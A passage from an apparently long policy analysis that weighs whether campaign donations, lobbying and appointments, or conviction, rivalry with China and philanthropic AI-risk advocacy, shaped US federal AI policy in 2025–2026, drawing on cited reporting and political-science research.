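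The Brockmans, Andreessen Horowitz and the chip makers Nvidia and AMD account for about $41 million of the election spending, or 6% of the whole estimate. Even this group has interests beyond AI, since Andreessen Horowitz also invests heavily in cryptocurrency. The estimate leaves out Ellison's reported $45 million and all ballroom gifts of unknown size. It is a reasonable minimum for what technology donors spent on Trump and his party, but it doesn't measure spending on AI policy.

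Claypool reached a much higher figure, $1.1 billion, because he counted more broadly. His total includes contributions from donors to Democrats, such as the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and money that donors had pledged but perhaps not yet paid. It also includes $314 million in lobbying by the whole electronics and internet sector, from Nvidia to eBay.

### Lobbying

Claypool reports that in the first three quarters of 2025, Meta spent $19.8 million on federal lobbying, Amazon $14 million, Google and its parent company $10.4 million, Oracle $8.7 million and Microsoft $6.9 million. These companies also lobby on taxes, competition law, online safety and government contracts. The disclosure forms do not break down spending by subject, so nobody can calculate from them how much went to AI.

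Figures for companies whose business is mainly AI are smaller and more informative. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, published by the news arm of the government watchdog group POGO, covers OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia. Together they spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. The Brockmans' single gift to MAGA Inc. equals two-thirds of that $37 million.

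The companies' lobbying grew fastest after Trump had revoked Biden's order in January 2025, as Congress considered new bills and public opinion turned against data centres. Lobbying therefore does not easily explain that month's change in policy, and the companies appear to have been responding to the threat of regulation. Some companies favour more oversight, according to a POGO article, though Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO in the same article that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". The $37 million includes lobbying by Anthropic, which also funds Public First's campaign for stronger safeguards.

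### Access to the president and his advisers

The simplest claim about this money is that it gives donors access to Trump. The Independent's *Trump's super PAC has ballooned to $200M thanks to Musk* reports that he has held fundraising dinners costing as much as seven figures a seat. Altman and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, each attended a $1 million-a-seat dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club.

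According to the Revolving Door Project's *PCAST is Another Lever of Corporate Influence* (2026), Huang told the podcaster Joe Rogan that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had described him as a "national treasure" and invited him to call whenever he needed the president. Huang said someone was available "every single time I called".

This is good evidence of access, but it does not show that the gifts produced it. Nvidia makes the chips that most advanced AI depends on, and it became the most valuable company in the world. Any president would probably take its chief executive's calls. Donations make more difference for people whom officials would otherwise have ignored, and few of the people in the ledger were in that position. The dinners may have bought more time, or time with fewer officials present to disagree.

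The Revolving Door Project also objects to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Trump named its first members in March 2026, as the White House announced in *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026). By the project's count, 12 of the 13 members were technology executives or investors and only one was a scientist. They included Andreessen, Ellison, Huang, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Google's co-founder Sergey Brin. The project argues that membership lets them press their companies' interests on the president without hiring lobbyists. The council can only advise, and Trump appointed these members more than a year after he revoked Biden's order on AI, so the council's advice might help explain later decisions but not the revocation.

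### David Sacks's appointment and investments

Appointments could matter more than access, because an official keeps influencing decisions after a donor's meeting would have ended. The Campaign Legal Center says in *Trump's Corrupt Transactions* (2026) that no other president appears to have put so many wealthy donors into his cabinet and agencies. The central case for AI policy is Sacks, a venture capitalist who held a $12 million fundraiser for Trump at his San Francisco house in 2024. That December, Trump named him adviser on AI and cryptocurrency.

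Sacks asked to keep working at his investment firm, Craft Ventures, and Trump agreed. He could stay because he joined the government as a "special government employee", a temporary adviser who may work up to 130 days in any 365 and can keep outside jobs that full-time officials normally have to give up. Federal criminal law still bars these advisers from government matters that affect their own finances, unless the government grants a waiver.

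The White House gave Sacks two waivers in 2025, one for cryptocurrency and one for AI. It reasoned that he had sold or was selling most of the relevant assets, and that the rest were "not so substantial" as to influence his work. He and his firm sold more than $200 million in cryptocurrency and were also selling stakes in Amazon, Meta and Musk's xAI. The White House said he had begun or finished selling over 99% of the holdings that might raise a conflict of interest.

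The New York Times' *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025) reached a very different conclusion from the same filings. Its reporters counted 708 technology investments that Sacks still held, directly or through Craft, at least 449 of them with ties to AI. The waiver classed only 11 of the AI-linked investments as AI interests. It listed the other 438 as software or hardware companies, although they advertised AI products or services and 41 of them had "AI" in their names.

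Both accounts can be accurate. The White House measured how much Sacks had sold of his potentially conflicting holdings, and the Times counted the companies he still had a stake in. Hundreds of small start-up holdings could be worth little, or one could become very valuable. The filings do not give the value of what remained, so outsiders cannot work out what Sacks stood to gain.

Sacks's spokeswoman called the conflict-of-interest story false and said government service had cost him money. She added that the Office of Government Ethics had decided he should sell his investments in some types of AI company but not others. Kathleen Clark, a government ethics specialist at Washington University in St. Louis, called his ethics waivers a "sham" and compared them to a pardon issued in advance (Michigan Public, *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments*, 2025).

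A second dispute concerned how many days Sacks had worked in government. In a letter released in September 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren and seven other members of Congress asked him for a list of those days (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025). They calculated that if he had worked every business day since the inauguration, he would have reached the 130-day limit on 25 July. Craft said Sacks was dividing his weeks between Washington and California to stay under the limit. He gave up the post in March 2026 but stayed on as co-chair of the science council, and CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* still called him a top Trump adviser on AI that September.

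Hashim (2026) found that two of the three directors of Innovation Council Action, a dark money group that campaigns for light AI rules, are senior executives at Craft, Sacks's venture capital firm (*Innovation Council’s directors include execs at David Sacks’ VC firm*).

Sacks had a conflict of interest whether or not it changed his advice. The Times reported that he argued inside the White House for selling more American chips abroad, and that some colleagues worried about national security. His investments could explain that position, but so could a sincere belief that the United States wins if the rest of the world uses its technology. Even his opponent Steve Bannon, who also attacked the conflicts, told NPR that his "bigger problem" was Sacks's judgment. Conflict-of-interest law exists because outsiders can rarely tell such motives apart, which is also why the investments alone cannot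 prove that money drove his advice.

### Who drafted the policy

Critics also say that the industry wrote the rules, a claim that is easiest to defend in a loose sense. Sacks helped draft the July 2025 action plan while a partner in an investment firm, and he presented it at an event co-hosted by his own podcast, *All-In*. The podcast had offered sponsors a private reception and other events for $1 million each. According to the Times, Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, prevented the podcast from being the sole host. Sacks's spokeswoman said the reception never happened and the podcast lost money on the event.

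In a stricter sense, drafting means that officials adopted text that companies supplied. Public Citizen says that Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI each asked the White House to override state AI laws before Trump signed his December order, but companies, unions and charities all make requests of governments. To show drafting, the critics would need to match a company's proposed wording with the final text, or find an official who described the exchange.

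Trump announced the ballroom project eight days after he released the action plan, which makes it less likely that the ballroom gifts bought the plan. A donor could still have given out of gratitude, or because both sides expected a gift.

### Fear of retaliation

Companies may also have paid because they feared what Trump would do to them. In that case, the president had more power than the donors, who gave to protect themselves. The law professor Fred McChesney called this "rent extraction" in *Money for Nothing* (1997): politicians threaten to harm businesses, and businesses pay them not to.

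Public Citizen's own examples fit this account at least as well as they fit bribery. Meta, Google and X paid to settle lawsuits that Trump had filed. Amazon planned to show customers how much Trump's tariffs had added to prices. Trump made an angry call to its founder, Jeff Bezos, and the plan did not go ahead. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon then declared it a supply-chain risk. Other AI companies could see what might happen to them if they quarrelled with the government.

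The pressure extended to political giving. Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* cites an NBC News report that the White House was unhappy about AI donors' gifts to Leading the Future, because the network also supported Democrats. The network's main funders drew these complaints even though they had already given millions to Trump's causes.

If fear explains much of the giving, the amounts are a poor guide to what donors received. A frightened company might pay $1 million just to be left alone. OpenAI still had to limit the release of GPT-5.6 in June 2026, nine months after its president's $25 million gift. Trump denied that money gave executives influence over him. "They're not going to get anything from me," he said of those who attended his inauguration.

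### What research on money in politics suggests

A list of donors who received favours is weak evidence that donating helped them unless they are compared with similar companies that didn't donate. The investigative news site Sludge (2025) traced benefits to more than 150 inaugural and ballroom donors, but almost every large company has some business before the federal government, and an administration that favours business will please many companies that gave nothing. Political scientists have tried to compare donors with similar non-donors, mostly in studies of Congress.

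The clearest result is that congressional offices give more access to people they know are donors. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman ran a field experiment with a liberal advocacy group and published it in 2016 as *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*. The group asked 191 congressional offices to meet with members of the group who had given to political campaigns. It told some offices, chosen at random, that the visitors were donors, and told the others only that they were constituents. Senior staff or the member of Congress took part in about 19% of cases when the office knew about the donations and in 5.5% when it did not. For the member or the chief of staff alone, the figures were 12.5% and 2.4%.

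The offices that received the information were chosen at random, so the visitors' wealth, views or importance cannot explain the difference. The experiment is therefore better evidence on access than anything in the ledger. It supports the claim that a president's staff would treat a donor of $25 million differently from an unknown citizen. It is weaker evidence about Huang or Altman, who could have obtained meetings anyway, and it did not test whether meetings changed policy.

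Studies of policy itself give less support to the money explanation. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), by Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder, reviewed about 40 studies of campaign donations and votes in Congress. In three out of four tests, donations either had no statistically significant effect or were associated with votes against the donor's interest. Its own analysis found that party, constituents and a legislator's established views accounted for voting, and that donations had almost no additional effect. Donors mostly support politicians who already agree with them, which makes donations look more influential than they are.

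The paper's title refers to a puzzle the economist Gordon Tullock raised. Candidates, parties and political groups raised about $3 billion for the 2000 national elections, when the federal government was spending about $2 trillion a year. If gifts reliably bought policy, companies should have been giving far more. The paper concluded that most donors give because they enjoy taking part in politics, much as other people give to charity.

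These findings are hard to apply to Trump's super PAC. A company PAC could give a candidate at most $10,000 in an election cycle, and most gave much less. The Brockmans' $25 million gift was 2,500 times that maximum. Votes in Congress are public and involve hundreds of people, whereas a president can change a policy alone with a signature or a telephone call. The idea that donors give for enjoyment also does not easily explain why Greg Brockman's political giving rose from $2,700 to $50 million within a few years, though the growth in his fortune and in his interest in AI policy could explain some of the increase. The older research gives good reason to doubt that a $1 million gift buys a policy, but it cannot rule out an effect from $25 million.

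For *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page collected 1,779 proposed policy changes on which pollsters had questioned the public between 1981 and 2002, and checked whether the government adopted each within four years. They compared the views of people with middle incomes, people at the 90th percentile of income, and organised interest groups. When only one in five affluent people supported a change, the government adopted it about 18% of the time; when four in five did, the government adopted it about 45% of the time. The views of average citizens made almost no difference to whether a change was adopted once Gilens and Page controlled for the views of the affluent and the interest groups.

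Critics replied that the groups rarely disagreed. *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), by J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien, used the same data and found that majorities of the middle and affluent groups took opposite sides on only 185 of the 1,779 proposals. The affluent got their way on 53% of those and the middle group on 47%. Gilens and Page had anticipated part of this objection, arguing that a middle-income voter who gets a policy only because richer people also want it does not have much influence.

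The critics weaken the claim that the affluent dominate, but both sides studied people with good professional incomes, not billionaires, and neither measured political donations. The findings are consistent with a government that ignored public support for AI rules in 2025, but they do not show that donations were the reason. They also do not easily explain why the same administration moved towards safety a year later, while the donors were still giving.

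The study most relevant to the lobbying figures is *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner, Jeffrey Berry, Marie Hojnacki, David Kimball and Beth Leech. They followed 98 issues that lobbyists worked on in Washington between 1999 and 2002 and interviewed more than 300 people involved. After four years, policy had not changed on about six in ten of the issues. The side with more money won only about half the time. Well-funded groups often face other well-funded groups, and existing policy usually reflects an earlier balance of power between them. Support from senior officials predicted success much better than lobbying budgets or campaign contributions did.

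That last finding suggests the most plausible version of the money explanation for AI. Lobbying budgets of a few million dollars a quarter probably did little by themselves, but an ally such as Sacks in the White House could have done a lot. Existing policy also came to favor the industry's opponents of regulation. In 2024 they needed someone to remove Biden's order, and the new president did so within hours of taking office. Since then the United States has had no binding federal safety rules for frontier models, so these companies mostly need Congress to do nothing. Money is better suited to blocking legislation than to winning new laws, including the statute overriding state AI laws that many of the same companies want.

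## The case that conviction and rivalry with China drove the change

Trump's advisers and their allies in the technology industry say nobody had to pay them to oppose Biden's AI policy. In their account, Trump campaigned on deregulation, free speech and beating China, won, and did what he had promised, and the donors supported him because they already agreed with him. They add that money did shape Biden's policy, through a network of wealthy philanthropists who fear an AI catastrophe.

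### Why Andreessen and Horowitz backed Trump

Marc Andreessen and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, explained their choice of Trump before the election. In *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024), published on 5 July 2024, they called bad government policy the biggest threat to start-ups. Eleven days later they endorsed Trump in a 90-minute podcast. *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump* (Hetzner, 2024) lists their three complaints about Biden: taxes, AI and cryptocurrency.

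Andreessen said tax was the deciding issue for him. The Biden administration had proposed a 25% tax on unrealised gains (increases in the value of assets the owner has not sold) for people worth more than $100 million. He argued that founders would have to sell part of their companies every year to pay it, and that it would end venture capital.

The two men objected that Biden's AI order would hand the technology to a few large companies. Andreessen predicted an "OPEC of AI", after the oil producers' cartel. He also recalled Biden officials saying that the government had classified whole areas of physics in the nuclear era and could do the same to the mathematics behind AI. Sam Altman has disputed Andreessen's account of meetings with the administration, according to All Global News' *Sam Altman Disputes Marc Andreessen's Account of AI Meetings with Biden Administration*.

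The order did not restrict mathematics or require anyone to get a licence. But the fear of stricter rules had some basis, because Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had proposed licensing AI developers in 2023.

Horowitz contrasted this with what Trump had told them over dinner at his New Jersey golf club. Mike Masnick transcribes the passage in Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*. By Horowitz's account, Trump called AI "very scary, but we absolutely have to win", because a world in which China won would be very bad. Horowitz thought this wiser than Biden's attempt to regulate dangers that did not yet exist, which he compared to outlawing cars because somebody might one day build one that goes 500 miles an hour and nobody can control. He said the government should wait to regulate until something happened that required it.

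Andreessen held these views before he supported Trump. He published an essay against AI regulation, *Why AI Will Save the World*, in June 2023, four months before Biden signed the order. He had also backed five Democratic presidential candidates between 1996 and 2016, according to The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*. This history fits the claim that donors backed a view they already held, as research on Congress would also lead one to expect.

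It does not separate conviction from financial interest. People like Andreessen would have paid the tax, and his firm owns stakes in AI and cryptocurrency companies. A critic at Tech Policy Press argues that the firm's talk of "Little Tech" is window dressing and that its political spending follows its investments. Many investors probably have both motives, because they put money into what they believe in.

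### Vance in Paris and the argument about China

On 11 February 2025, three weeks after Trump revoked Biden's order, Vice President JD Vance told foreign governments at a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not "AI safety". Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists the four priorities he gave for the administration: making American AI the global standard, avoiding excessive regulation, keeping ideological bias out of AI, and ensuring that workers gain from it.

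Vance's most noticed line was that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025). He thought it would be won by building power plants and chip factories. He also said that this did not mean all safety concerns "go out the window" (Hodges, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, 2025). He warned that restricting AI now would "unfairly benefit incumbents" (R Street Institute, *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*), which was the cartel argument Andreessen had already made.

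David Sacks spoke more directly about China. At a conference in San Francisco in October 2025, he called it the only other country with the talent, resources and expertise to beat the United States in AI. Nolan (*Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, 2025) connects this to Sacks's complaint that differing state laws would create a "patchwork" and slow American companies down.

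Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, and Sriram Krishnan, a senior AI adviser, pushed the same programme. In *Trump’s AI agenda hands Silicon Valley the win*, Goldman (2025) describes them and Sacks as "accelerationists", people who want to develop and deploy AI as fast as possible. They think that if machines far more capable than people are coming anyway, the United States should build them before an authoritarian rival does.

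The argument depends on believing that leadership in AI brings large economic and military advantages, that China is close enough to take the lead, and that safety rules slow American developers enough to matter without slowing Chinese ones.

Biden's advisers agreed with much of this. In *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (Klein, 2025), Ben Buchanan, Biden's main adviser on AI, called it "fundamental for U.S. national security that we continue to lead AI". He said, for example, that a more capable system would help a country hack into an adversary's networks, sort through what it stole and defend its own networks. He did not want China to have that ability if the United States lacked it. Klein, who interviewed him, remarked that the need to reach human-level AI before China seemed to be the one point in American AI policy that nobody disputed.

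Rivalry with China therefore cannot explain the change of January 2025 by itself, because the outgoing administration was also concerned about it. The two administrations disagreed about whether safety rules would make the country lose its lead. Buchanan thought the United States could lead and still collect safety information. He also said Biden's team had tried to help AI companies protect their models from foreign spies.

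The evidence favours Buchanan on Biden's reporting duty itself, which required far too little paperwork to decide a race with China. Sacks and Andreessen have a better argument about what might have followed, such as licences or fifty different state laws, but neither has published an estimate of how much such rules would slow AI development.

People who want to beat China also disagree about how to do it. Buchanan, Sacks and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, all invoked national security, but they supported different policies on chip exports. Buchanan was a main architect of Biden's limits on selling advanced chips to China, and Amodei urged Trump to tighten such controls, while Sacks wanted to sell more chips abroad.

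### The free-speech argument

Some of the same people saw AI safety rules as a route to censorship. In their 2024 platform, Republicans promised AI development "rooted in free speech and human flourishing". In Paris, Vance said American AI would be free of ideological bias and that the United States would never restrict its citizens' speech, according to AP News' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025). Andreessen told The Free Press that AI censorship was "a million times more dangerous" than censorship on social media.

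Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, gave the fullest version of this argument in a September 2024 letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He said the Biden administration had pressed social media companies to remove posts about the origins of COVID-19 and other subjects, and noted that Vice President Kamala Harris had included misinformation among AI's great threats. Cruz argued that if officials who saw unwelcome opinions as dangerous also wrote the safety standards for AI, they could decide what Americans would see and share before the technology had matured.

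The letter raises a real concern, because a few companies' models answer questions for very many people, and a government that influenced those answers would have unusual power over opinion. But Cruz exaggerated what the order did. He wrote that it let officials monitor "all companies" developing or considering an AI model, leaving out the computing threshold that excluded nearly all of them. The order did not list misinformation among its examples of serious risk from such models, and it gave no official the power to approve a model's answers.

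The administration's later conduct also raises doubts about how general the principle was. In July 2025 Trump signed an order setting conditions on the political content of language models that federal agencies buy. His supporters can reply that the government, like any customer, may choose what it buys, and that the order does not restrict private use. But federal contracts are valuable, and a company that changes a model to win them may well change it for all its users.

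### Conviction and paid access

A donor can believe the case against regulation and still pay for the chance to present it to the president. Andreessen and Horowitz complained on their podcast that Biden would not see them, although they had met his chief of staff, his national security adviser and his commerce secretary. They had also asked at least half a dozen times to meet the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which was suing cryptocurrency companies. Trump had dinner with them for three hours. The Free Press reported that Andreessen gave at least $4.5 million to super PACs supporting Trump and spent about half his time at Mar-a-Lago after the election.

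Masnick concludes that the goal all along was access. He cites Jason Calacanis, an investor who hosts a podcast with Sacks. Calacanis told an interviewer that Silicon Valley had turned on Biden because he "didn't return their calls". He said business people like a president who works like a coin-operated machine, because they know what to pay. He also said he was explaining other people's attitude, not his own.

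Masnick's best evidence comes from June 2026, when the administration had just held back models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Masnick could find no sign that Andreessen or Horowitz regretted backing Trump, which is odd if they had backed him to stop the government from deciding which AI models the public may use.

They may have had other reasons. Trump still suited them on tax and cryptocurrency, and criticising him in public can be bad for business. Horowitz had also allowed for regulation once a real danger appeared, and Claude Mythos's hacking ability could count as one. At dinner, Trump had expressed both the fear and the wish to win that appear in his later policy. A president with those beliefs could loosen the rules in 2025 and tighten them when the danger looked closer, without any donor asking him to.

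Trump had publicly promised by July 2024 to repeal Biden's order, so gifts made after the election are not needed to explain the revocation. His victory does not show that voters wanted lighter AI rules, since the promise was one item under the fifth bullet of the platform's third chapter. Conviction explains less completely the decisions the platform did not mention, such as which chips to sell abroad and whom to appoint. Advisers had room to choose on those, which made access to the president more valuable.

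### Philanthropic money behind AI risk advocacy

The administration's second claim concerns effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do the most good they can with their donations and careers. Its early causes included global poverty and animal welfare. Many members later came to see advanced AI as a threat to humanity's long-term future.

The main funder of this work is Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. By October 2023 it had spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI, according to *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023).

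Matsakis describes several groups that had recently appeared in Washington. Open Philanthropy funded the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy through another think tank and also supported the Center for AI Safety, which had just registered its first federal lobbyist. The founder of Americans for Responsible Innovation said he was paying for it himself, and the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute relied on anonymous donors from technology and finance. The groups disagreed on details, but all were concerned with what might happen if AI became more powerful than people.

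Much of Open Philanthropy's money went to established institutions. It gave Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology $97 million between 2019 and 2021 and was almost the center's only funder, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). The center's founding director, Jason Matheny, joined the Biden White House in March 2021 and hired Buchanan from Georgetown.

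The Examiner obtained the hiring documents, which show that Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and the federal government reimbursed the university every month. So the donors did not pay him for his government work, though they had funded the center that employed him before. Buchanan told the newspaper that he followed all ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He also pointed out that Trump has hired AI experts under the same law.

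### Fellows in Congress and the agencies

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows, who worked as junior staff in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarises where they worked. Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer's three main partners on AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. Blumenthal's fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Others worked in the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, and for the House and Senate committees that handle science and technology.

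This was legal under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets nonprofits cover the pay of experts on loan to the government. A separate organisation, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, ran the fellowship with Open Philanthropy's money. The New American reported that Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, denied that the funder had a say in choosing, training or placing the fellows.

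A programme that recruits people interested in AI risk will send such people to Congress, so there would have been little need to choose individual fellows. A member with a small staff will often rely on the one person in the office who knows the subject, so the fellows probably influenced which dangers members heard about first. Their influence did not lead to new laws on AI developers, since Congress passed none.

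Critics disagreed about whom the fellows helped. Cruz thought they were advancing large AI companies' plans to shut out competitors through regulation. Some of the people Politico interviewed worried instead that talk of distant catastrophe would distract Congress from regulating present harms, which would restrict the companies immediately.

### RAND and Biden's order

The best-documented case of influence concerns RAND, a research organisation that works mostly for the US government. Matheny became its president in 2022. In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND staff had given the White House substantial drafts for Biden's AI order and had been particularly involved in section 4, which contained the reporting duty for frontier models. Matheny had told colleagues about RAND's help shortly before Biden signed the order.

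RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, said it exists to research important subjects and share the results, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023). RAND also played down its part in the executive order, saying it had made initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz pointed out that the order contained all six policies that a senior RAND official, Jeff Alstott, had recommended to a Senate subcommittee six weeks earlier.

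Open Philanthropy had given RAND $5.5 million in April 2023, to spend as Matheny chose. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) lists another $10.5 million in October, the month Biden signed the order. Open Philanthropy gave $2.5 million more in 2024 and later $6 million for RAND's technology and security centre. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* (2025) lists another $2.5 million, bringing the five gifts to $27 million.

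Politico's reporting is better evidence of outside drafting than Public Citizen and its allies have produced about technology companies and Trump's orders, because Politico identified the organisation, the section and the written drafts. Anyone who objects to outsiders writing policy for Trump should be uncomfortable with this case too.

But the evidence is too weak to call this "capture". Presidents often ask think tanks for help, and Open Philanthropy's gifts were a small part of RAND's budget. RAND's known work centred on one section of a very long order, and effective altruists had little interest in the order's civil-rights and labour parts. Biden's staff could also reject any draft they disliked. RAND probably had a large influence on the frontier-model section and much less on the rest.

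### Whether the philanthropists stood to profit

Capture normally means that a private interest benefits, and most philanthropic funders of risk advocacy do not sell AI. Cruz was wrong to call Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI, but there were financial and personal ties. In early 2021, Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in total. When Biden signed the order, Matheny was one of five members of the trust that helps oversee Anthropic.

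By 2025 Moskovitz's stake was reportedly worth about $500 million, and the Examiner says he moved it to his charity that year to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. He had held a private stake in an AI company the whole time his foundation was paying for work on AI policy, and critics were entitled to object to that.

Moskovitz seems to have given the money out of conviction, and profit is a weak explanation for it. Open Philanthropy was funding Georgetown's center two years before Anthropic existed. By October 2023 it had given more than twice as much to AI risk work as all investors combined had put into Anthropic's first round. Biden's reporting duty would also have applied to Anthropic.

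That is a problem for Trump's allies, because the same standard applies to Andreessen and Moskovitz. Either sincere belief clears both men of buying policy, or their gifts are suspect even if they are sincere. Moskovitz has less to gain from the policies he pays to promote, but voters chose neither man, and a wealthy person acting on principle can distort a public debate as much as one acting for profit.

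### The charge against Anthropic

Anthropic does sell AI, so the accusation fits it better. On 14 October 2025, in reply to a post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, Sacks wrote that the company was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that he also called the company "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups. Krishnan joined in, accusing an "AI safety industrial complex" of using its influence in California to impose AI laws on the whole country.

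Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration on many subjects, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, Amodei published a statement that rejected "inaccurate claims" about Anthropic's positions and praised Vance's view that policy should increase AI's benefits and limit its harms.

Sacks raised the subject again in March 2026, writing that Biden's AI staff had gone to work for Anthropic as soon as the administration ended. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative campaign group, reported that the post had nearly 60 million views. It is fair to scrutinise such moves, because officials may favour a company they hope to join. But people worried about AI risk could also be expected to take jobs at the company that talks about it most. Sacks did not name a decision that a future job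 had influenced.

Companies sometimes ask for regulation because it is harder on smaller rivals, which have less revenue to cover the cost of lawyers and audits. If Anthropic were following this strategy, it should favour rules that are expensive for newcomers, such as a licence that every developer needs.

Anthropic's record only partly supports Sacks's argument. Nolan notes that Anthropic was the only major AI company to back SB 53, a 2025 California law that requires leading developers to disclose more about safety. Those requirements apply to Anthropic and its largest competitors, but not to a typical start-up. Sacks has a better argument about Anthropic's opposition to a proposal in Congress to block state AI laws for ten years, because a small company would struggle to follow many different state laws. But many of those laws deal with deepfakes, discrimination or children's safety,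 and other groups campaigned for them.

Anthropic could still gain in less direct ways. Disclosure rules might embarrass rivals that spend less on safety, and a reputation for caution attracts some customers. The export controls it wants would hold back Chinese competitors. But its positions have repeatedly brought it into conflict with the federal government, a potentially enormous customer. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) considers it convenient for accelerationists to claim that safety talk is just a commercial tactic.

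Sacks made the charge nine months after Trump revoked Biden's order, which limits how much it can explain that decision. Cruz's letter and Politico's articles came earlier and may have hardened Republican opinion against the order, but by October 2025 Sacks was mainly arguing about state AI regulation.

### How the sums compare

The two sides spend money differently, so a single total for each would be misleading. The figures below cover different years, and the industry's lobbying and election figures come from the records that Lazzaro, Claypool, Public Citizen and NOTUS used.

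| Kind of money | Funders of risk advocacy | Technology companies and their investors |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | Open Philanthropy: more than $330 million in all by October 2023; about $32 million a year to Georgetown's center in 2019–21; $16 million to RAND in 2023 | No comparable total |
| Lobbying | No comparable total; the Center for AI Safety registered its first federal lobbyist in 2023 | Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft: nearly $69 million in 2022. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle: about $60 million in the first nine months of 2025 |
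| Election spending | Mainly Anthropic's money for Public First, in the 2026 campaign | Greg and Anna Brockman: $50 million in autumn 2025, half to MAGA Inc. and half to Leading the Future |

Open Philanthropy began making grants on AI risk in 2015, so $330 million averages roughly $40 million a year. That total includes technical research with no political purpose, and Georgetown's center spends much of its time on China and military technology. The lobbying figures are also inflated because they cover subjects other than AI.

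Even after generous allowances for both, the industry had far more money for lobbying and elections in 2025. The philanthropists' advantage was in expertise. A few million dollars for people who can draft a technical order may accomplish more than the same amount in lobbying fees if the officials in charge want the order, as they did under Biden. Buchanan and Biden's other AI advisers left office in January 2025. The grants to RAND continued, but its section of the order was revoked within hours.

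## The case that AI risk advocacy brought safety back into federal policy

Through 2025, senior Trump administration officials openly scorned warnings about catastrophic AI risk. David Sacks spoke of a "doomer industrial complex", and Michael Kratsios complained that international efforts to govern AI "maintain a general atmosphere of fear". By May 2026 the administration was discussing government reviews of new models before release. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* notes that administration officials had once mocked this idea.

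Risk advocates think that events proved them right and that the public and part of Trump's base then sided with them. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Michael Kleinman, head of US policy at the Future of Life Institute, making this argument. He said that Anthropic's Mythos was only the first model to pose a significant national-security threat, that opinion was "solidifying on both the left and the right", and that pressure on the government would keep growing.

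### The advocates and their demands

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned that AI could wipe out humanity, called in 2023 for a pause in developing the most powerful models. In 2026 it publicised support for narrower measures that would have the government test models before release and give it the power to block any that threaten national security.

Americans for Responsible Innovation lobbies for AI safeguards in Washington. In May 2026 it sent the White House three recommendations, which Rocco lists in *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House’s AI Oversight Proposals*. The group asked for mandatory tests of whether frontier models can help with cyberattacks and weapons, federal contracts only for companies that pass security reviews, and a permanent enforcement office in the Commerce Department.

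Humans First is a conservative group chaired by Amy Kremer, a longtime Tea Party activist and Trump supporter. Its slogan is "technology should serve humans ... not replace them". The group asked for mandatory tests and for government approval before a company could deploy a dangerous model, which amounts to a licence.

The AI Policy Institute conducts polls and briefs policymakers on what it calls the catastrophic risks of superintelligence, according to its *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026). A sister organisation, the AI Policy Network, campaigns for legislation.

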